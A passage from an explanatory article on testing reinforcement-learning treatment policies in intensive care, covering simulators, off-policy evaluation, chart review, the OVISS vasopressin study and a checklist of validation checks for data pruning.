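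*EpiCare*, by Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, simulates chronic diseases instead. The patient's disease state is hidden, and the record contains only symptoms. According to *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), there are 16 treatments, and the reward is 64 for remission and −64 for an adverse event, with a small penalty for each treatment. EpiCare includes an "oracle" policy that has access to the hidden state and a "standard of care" policy that represents a doctor who knows how well each treatment works on average but not which state the patient is in.

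A demanding test would mix stays from the two policies, for example 80% from the standard policy and 20% from the oracle. The better doctors would then be a minority, and their reasons would be missing from the record, as in the example of treatments A and B. Pruning by consensus might well delete their stays first, and the tester could detect this.

Newer simulators allow other tests. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) simulates patients with sepsis or low blood pressure whose condition changes continuously and whose treatment can start at irregular times. A tester could record the patients' readings only once an hour and check whether doctors who react quickly get worse scores. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (2019) describes a sepsis simulator built to test IRL, but the simulator's "true" reward was learned from clinicians' trajectories. It can be used to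 check whether a program recovers a known reward, though its best policy may still reflect the clinicians' habits.

A score that finds planted errors may still miss other kinds of error. Bedi's outlier detector, for example, caught trembling robot arms but was little use for detecting dropped objects.

### Estimating outcomes from old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from data gathered under a different one. The basic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have done. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, give the weight of a stay as a product over its decisions:

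w = Π π_new(a | s)/π_doctors(a | s).

On the ward where doctors customarily wait, they treat 30 of 100 patients, and 24 of those 30 recover. To evaluate a policy that treats everyone, each treated patient gets a weight of 1/0.3 = 3.33 and each untreated patient a weight of 0. The estimated recovery rate is 24 × 3.33/100 = 80%, which is correct. The recovery rate under the doctors' own choices is 52%, so this test can expose a bad habit that the whole ward shares.

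The estimate can vary widely by chance. If doctors happened to treat 40 of the 100 patients and 32 recovered, the same formula would give 107%. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which gives 32/40 = 80%. This estimate is slightly biased in small samples but much more stable.

The problem is worse for longer stays because the weights of the individual decisions are multiplied together. If the policy always treats, any stay in which the doctor waited even once gets a weight of zero. The table shows how many of 10,000 stays keep a weight above zero if doctors treat in 30% of decisions and each decision is independent.

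| Decisions per stay | New policy always treats | New policy never treats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| 5 | 24 | 1,681 |
| 10 | fewer than 1 | 282 |

With ten decisions per stay, data from 10,000 patients are not enough to evaluate the policy that would correct the doctors, but they still include 282 usable stays for evaluating the harmful policy.

Most learned policies are less extreme, and the weights are uneven rather than zero. The effective sample size measures how much information is left:

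n_eff = (Σw)²/Σw².

Four stays with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. If one stay has a weight of 10 and the other three each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size falls to 169/103, or about 1.6, because a single stay determines most of the result. Smart Imitator's mortality estimate had this weakness.

Doubly robust estimators depend less on the weights because they start from a model's prediction and use the weighted patients only to correct it. Suppose a model predicts that 70% of treated patients recover, which implies 21 recoveries among the 30 who were treated, but 24 recovered. Each of the 3 extra recoveries has a weight of 3.33, so the correction across 100 patients is 3 × 3.33/100 = 0.10, which raises the estimate to 80%. If the prediction is good, the corrections are small and a few heavily weighted patients distort the estimate less.

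None of these methods removes confounding. On the ward where mild and severe patients share one state, importance sampling uses the unadjusted recovery rates and ranks "never treat" 20 points above "always treat". In fact, 65% of patients would recover if everyone were treated, and 50% if nobody were. The same thing seems to happen with real data. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) reports that in sepsis research, a policy of giving no drugs at all has scored well by the same methods that researchers use to justify learned policies.

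A simpler check has the same weakness. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes how Raghu and colleagues plotted mortality against the difference between the recommended dose and the dose given, and found that mortality was lowest when the two doses matched. On the mixed ward, such a plot would favour a policy of never treating, because the untreated patients match that policy and do better.

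Hargrave and colleagues tested how accurately five off-policy methods predict a policy's performance. They trained policies on simulated trials of eight diseases, with 131,072 patients each, then ran the policies in EpiCare to compare their true performance with the predictions. Several standard methods did poorly. Confounding can't explain this, because treatment in the trials was random and did not depend on the hidden disease state. Prediction from hospital records, where confounding is possible, is likely to be harder.

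*Position* (2024), which calls for a reassessment of the field, reports more than 17,000 evaluation runs on sepsis data. The results depended on the metric and on how the researchers defined states and rewards, and in some runs random policies beat the learned ones. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) recommends reporting several estimators with their uncertainty, the effective sample size and simple clinical baselines. Zhao also warns that agreement between estimators proves little, because they share assumptions.

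The analyst should evaluate the policies learned before and after pruning on the same test patients, including those whose stays the score would delete. The outcome should be something like survival rather than a learned reward, which would bring back the circularity that made pruning look beneficial on the ward with the waiting custom.

### Reading the charts beside the model

Ji and colleagues looked for flaws in a model by examining the cases where its advice was most surprising. They rebuilt the AI Clinician, a well-known sepsis treatment program published in 2018, from 20,090 intensive care admissions. They picked some patients because the program recommended much more aggressive treatment than doctors gave, and others because it predicted a far better outcome than the real one. For each patient, they used the model to simulate what would happen under its own policy and compared the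 result with the hospital's notes.

One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Her state occurred 632 times in the data, and doctors most often treated it with very little fluid and no vasopressor. The program recommended 848 ml of fluid over four hours plus a vasopressor, which doctors had chosen 6 of those times. In some simulations she left intensive care within four hours of receiving the vasopressor, although doctors would first wean her off it and monitor her. Her simulated blood pressure also hardly responded to the vasopressor, which normally works within half an hour.

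Six patients are too few to show that a treatment is best. If the treatment's true survival rate were 80%, all six would survive about a quarter of the time, and the treatment would look perfect. The AI Clinician learned from survival rather than an inferred reward, but a first-round policy in pruning relies on the same kind of transition estimates. If that policy made the same mistake, the deviation score would count 626 of the 632 decisions as losses.

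The second patient had septic symptoms, turned out to have advanced lung cancer, and died. All the model's simulations from the same starting state ended in survival. The measurements that defined the state probably couldn't distinguish this patient from people with a treatable infection. Ji and colleagues also found that the way the original researchers processed the data biased the model towards discharge.

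This method finds faults in a model but can't show how common they are, because it deliberately selects unusual cases. To test whether pruned stays contain worse care, the blinded review suggested earlier needs to use a random sample of pruned and retained stays, matched for length of stay and severity on arrival. Reviewers should read each chart only up to the decision being judged, because they will find it easier to fault the treatment if they know the patient died.

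Reviewers could classify each decision as a mistake, a reasonable alternative, a choice made for a good reason missing from the data, or a recording error. Suppose they find a mistake in 40% of pruned stays and 20% of retained ones. With 50 charts in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 18 percentage points, and with 100 it is about 12. So a few hundred charts would be enough to detect a large difference but not a small one. Some reviewers should come from other hospitals, where waiting for a second low reading may not be the custom.

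### A learned rule for vasopressin

Another hospital's patients provide a stronger test if its doctors have different habits. In the largest recent example for a learned treatment rule, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; *JAMA*, 2025), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues studied when doctors should add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. They used ordinary reinforcement learning with a handwritten reward, without IRL or pruning, but they also had to test a policy that disagrees with most doctors.

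The program learned from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. Each hour, it could start vasopressin or not. The reward combined death in hospital with blood pressure, lactate, organ failure and norepinephrine dose. The researchers tested the rule it learned on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals.

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
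| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Weighted importance sampling favoured the rule by 31 reward points (95% interval 15 to 52). That number depends on the weights in the reward, so it has no direct clinical meaning. In a separate analysis that adjusted for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death were 19% lower when treatment matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

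Of the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and whose doctors gave it, only 338 (14%) received it in the recommended hour. The mortality result also depended heavily on the analysis settings. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 changed the odds ratio to 0.91, with an interval that included no effect. The result also lost statistical significance with two-hour steps or with equal weights for all parts of the reward.

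Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46, which means that a hidden factor linked to both treatment and death by a risk ratio of 1.46 could explain the whole association. By the same formula, a ratio of about 1.27 could make the result statistically insignificant. Neither ratio is very large for patients this sick, and the data did not include the source of infection or how soon doctors controlled it.

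Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, add that the data left out antibiotics. They also object to the reward, which subtracts 20 for a death and adds 1 when the norepinephrine dose falls, so about 20 such falls over a long stay could offset a death. They think the simple rules that the program outperformed were too weak a comparison. One rule started vasopressin only above a norepinephrine dose of 0.7, whereas guidelines note that some doctors start it at 0.25 to 0.5.

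Randomised trials also give reason for caution. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04) for vasopressin and similar drugs. Those trials didn't test this rule's timing, so they don't refute it. SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, which discusses a later observational study, concludes that the severity of the shock matters more than any fixed time limit. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the intensivist Natalie Achamallah says that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

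The study also shows how much a consensus depends on the hospital. Doctors in the Boston data gave vasopressin to nearly half of these patients, while doctors in a Pennsylvania hospital system gave it to 24%. Pruning by consensus in Pennsylvania could therefore remove stays with early vasopressin use as outliers, although they would be close to normal in Boston. An analyst can find such cases by learning the reward in one place and scoring hospital stays in the other, but this test would miss a habit common to both.

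### Trials of learned policies

Only a prospective test can show what happens when doctors see a program's advice. Zhao's review, published in September 2026, describes such tests as scarce in healthcare. Randomised studies are more common for phone apps that send health prompts, where a badly timed message does little harm. However, these studies often measure whether people respond to the prompt, not whether their long-term health improves. The OVISS researchers plan to try their model in real clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*.

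A cautious first step is a silent trial, in which the program runs on live data but nobody treating the patient sees its output. This can reveal late or missing readings. In a pruning study, researchers could also ask doctors at the end of a shift why they made certain decisions, some the program had flagged and some it hadn't. Their reasons would be fresher than any gathered from a chart review years later.

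A silent trial can't show that patients benefit, and a randomised trial large enough to do so is expensive. About 40% of the patients in the OVISS test hospitals died. If a rule cut mortality to 38%, roughly the reduction in the pooled vasopressin trials, a trial would need about 9,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Comparing a policy learned from all stays with one learned after pruning could be even harder, because the two will agree about most patients. If they differ for one patient in ten, a trial that enrols everyone dilutes the effect tenfold and needs about a hundred times as many patients as a trial that randomises only patients in states where the policies disagree. The narrower trial makes more sense, and it is easier to justify ethically if doctors are also divided about those patients.

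### A minimum set of checks

Most pruning studies won't have a trial, but they can run these five checks on existing records:

1. Delete random stays at least 100 times and report how often this changes the reward as much as ranked pruning does. Bovenzi and colleagues did it once. The random stays should match the pruned ones in length and severity, since removing the sickest patients would change the reward whatever their care was like.
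2. Repeat the whole procedure with different clusterings and starting weights, and count the stays that it deletes every time. If each of five runs deleted an unrelated 20% of 5,000 stays, only one or two stays would be on all five lists.
3. Score the stays by both likelihood and deviation, using the repaired formulas. If each score deletes 1,000 of 5,000 stays, about 200 will overlap by chance. Clinicians should read some of the charts on which the scores disagree.
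4. Report pruning rates and patient outcomes by race, sex, age and severity, with margins of error and a correction for the number of comparisons.
5. Choose in advance an outcome that played no part in the reward or the scoring, such as death within 90 days, and compare pruned with retained stays after adjusting for severity on arrival. Where trials have settled a decision, the analyst can also check which group of stays followed the evidence more often.

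The first four checks can all pass on a ward where doctors share a bad habit. When 70% of patients wrongly go untreated, pruning differs clearly from random deletion, repeated runs agree, both scores pick the same stays, and every subgroup may lose the same share of its stays. The fifth check reveals the problem, because 80% of patients in the 20 deleted stays recovered, compared with 45% in the stays the analyst kept.
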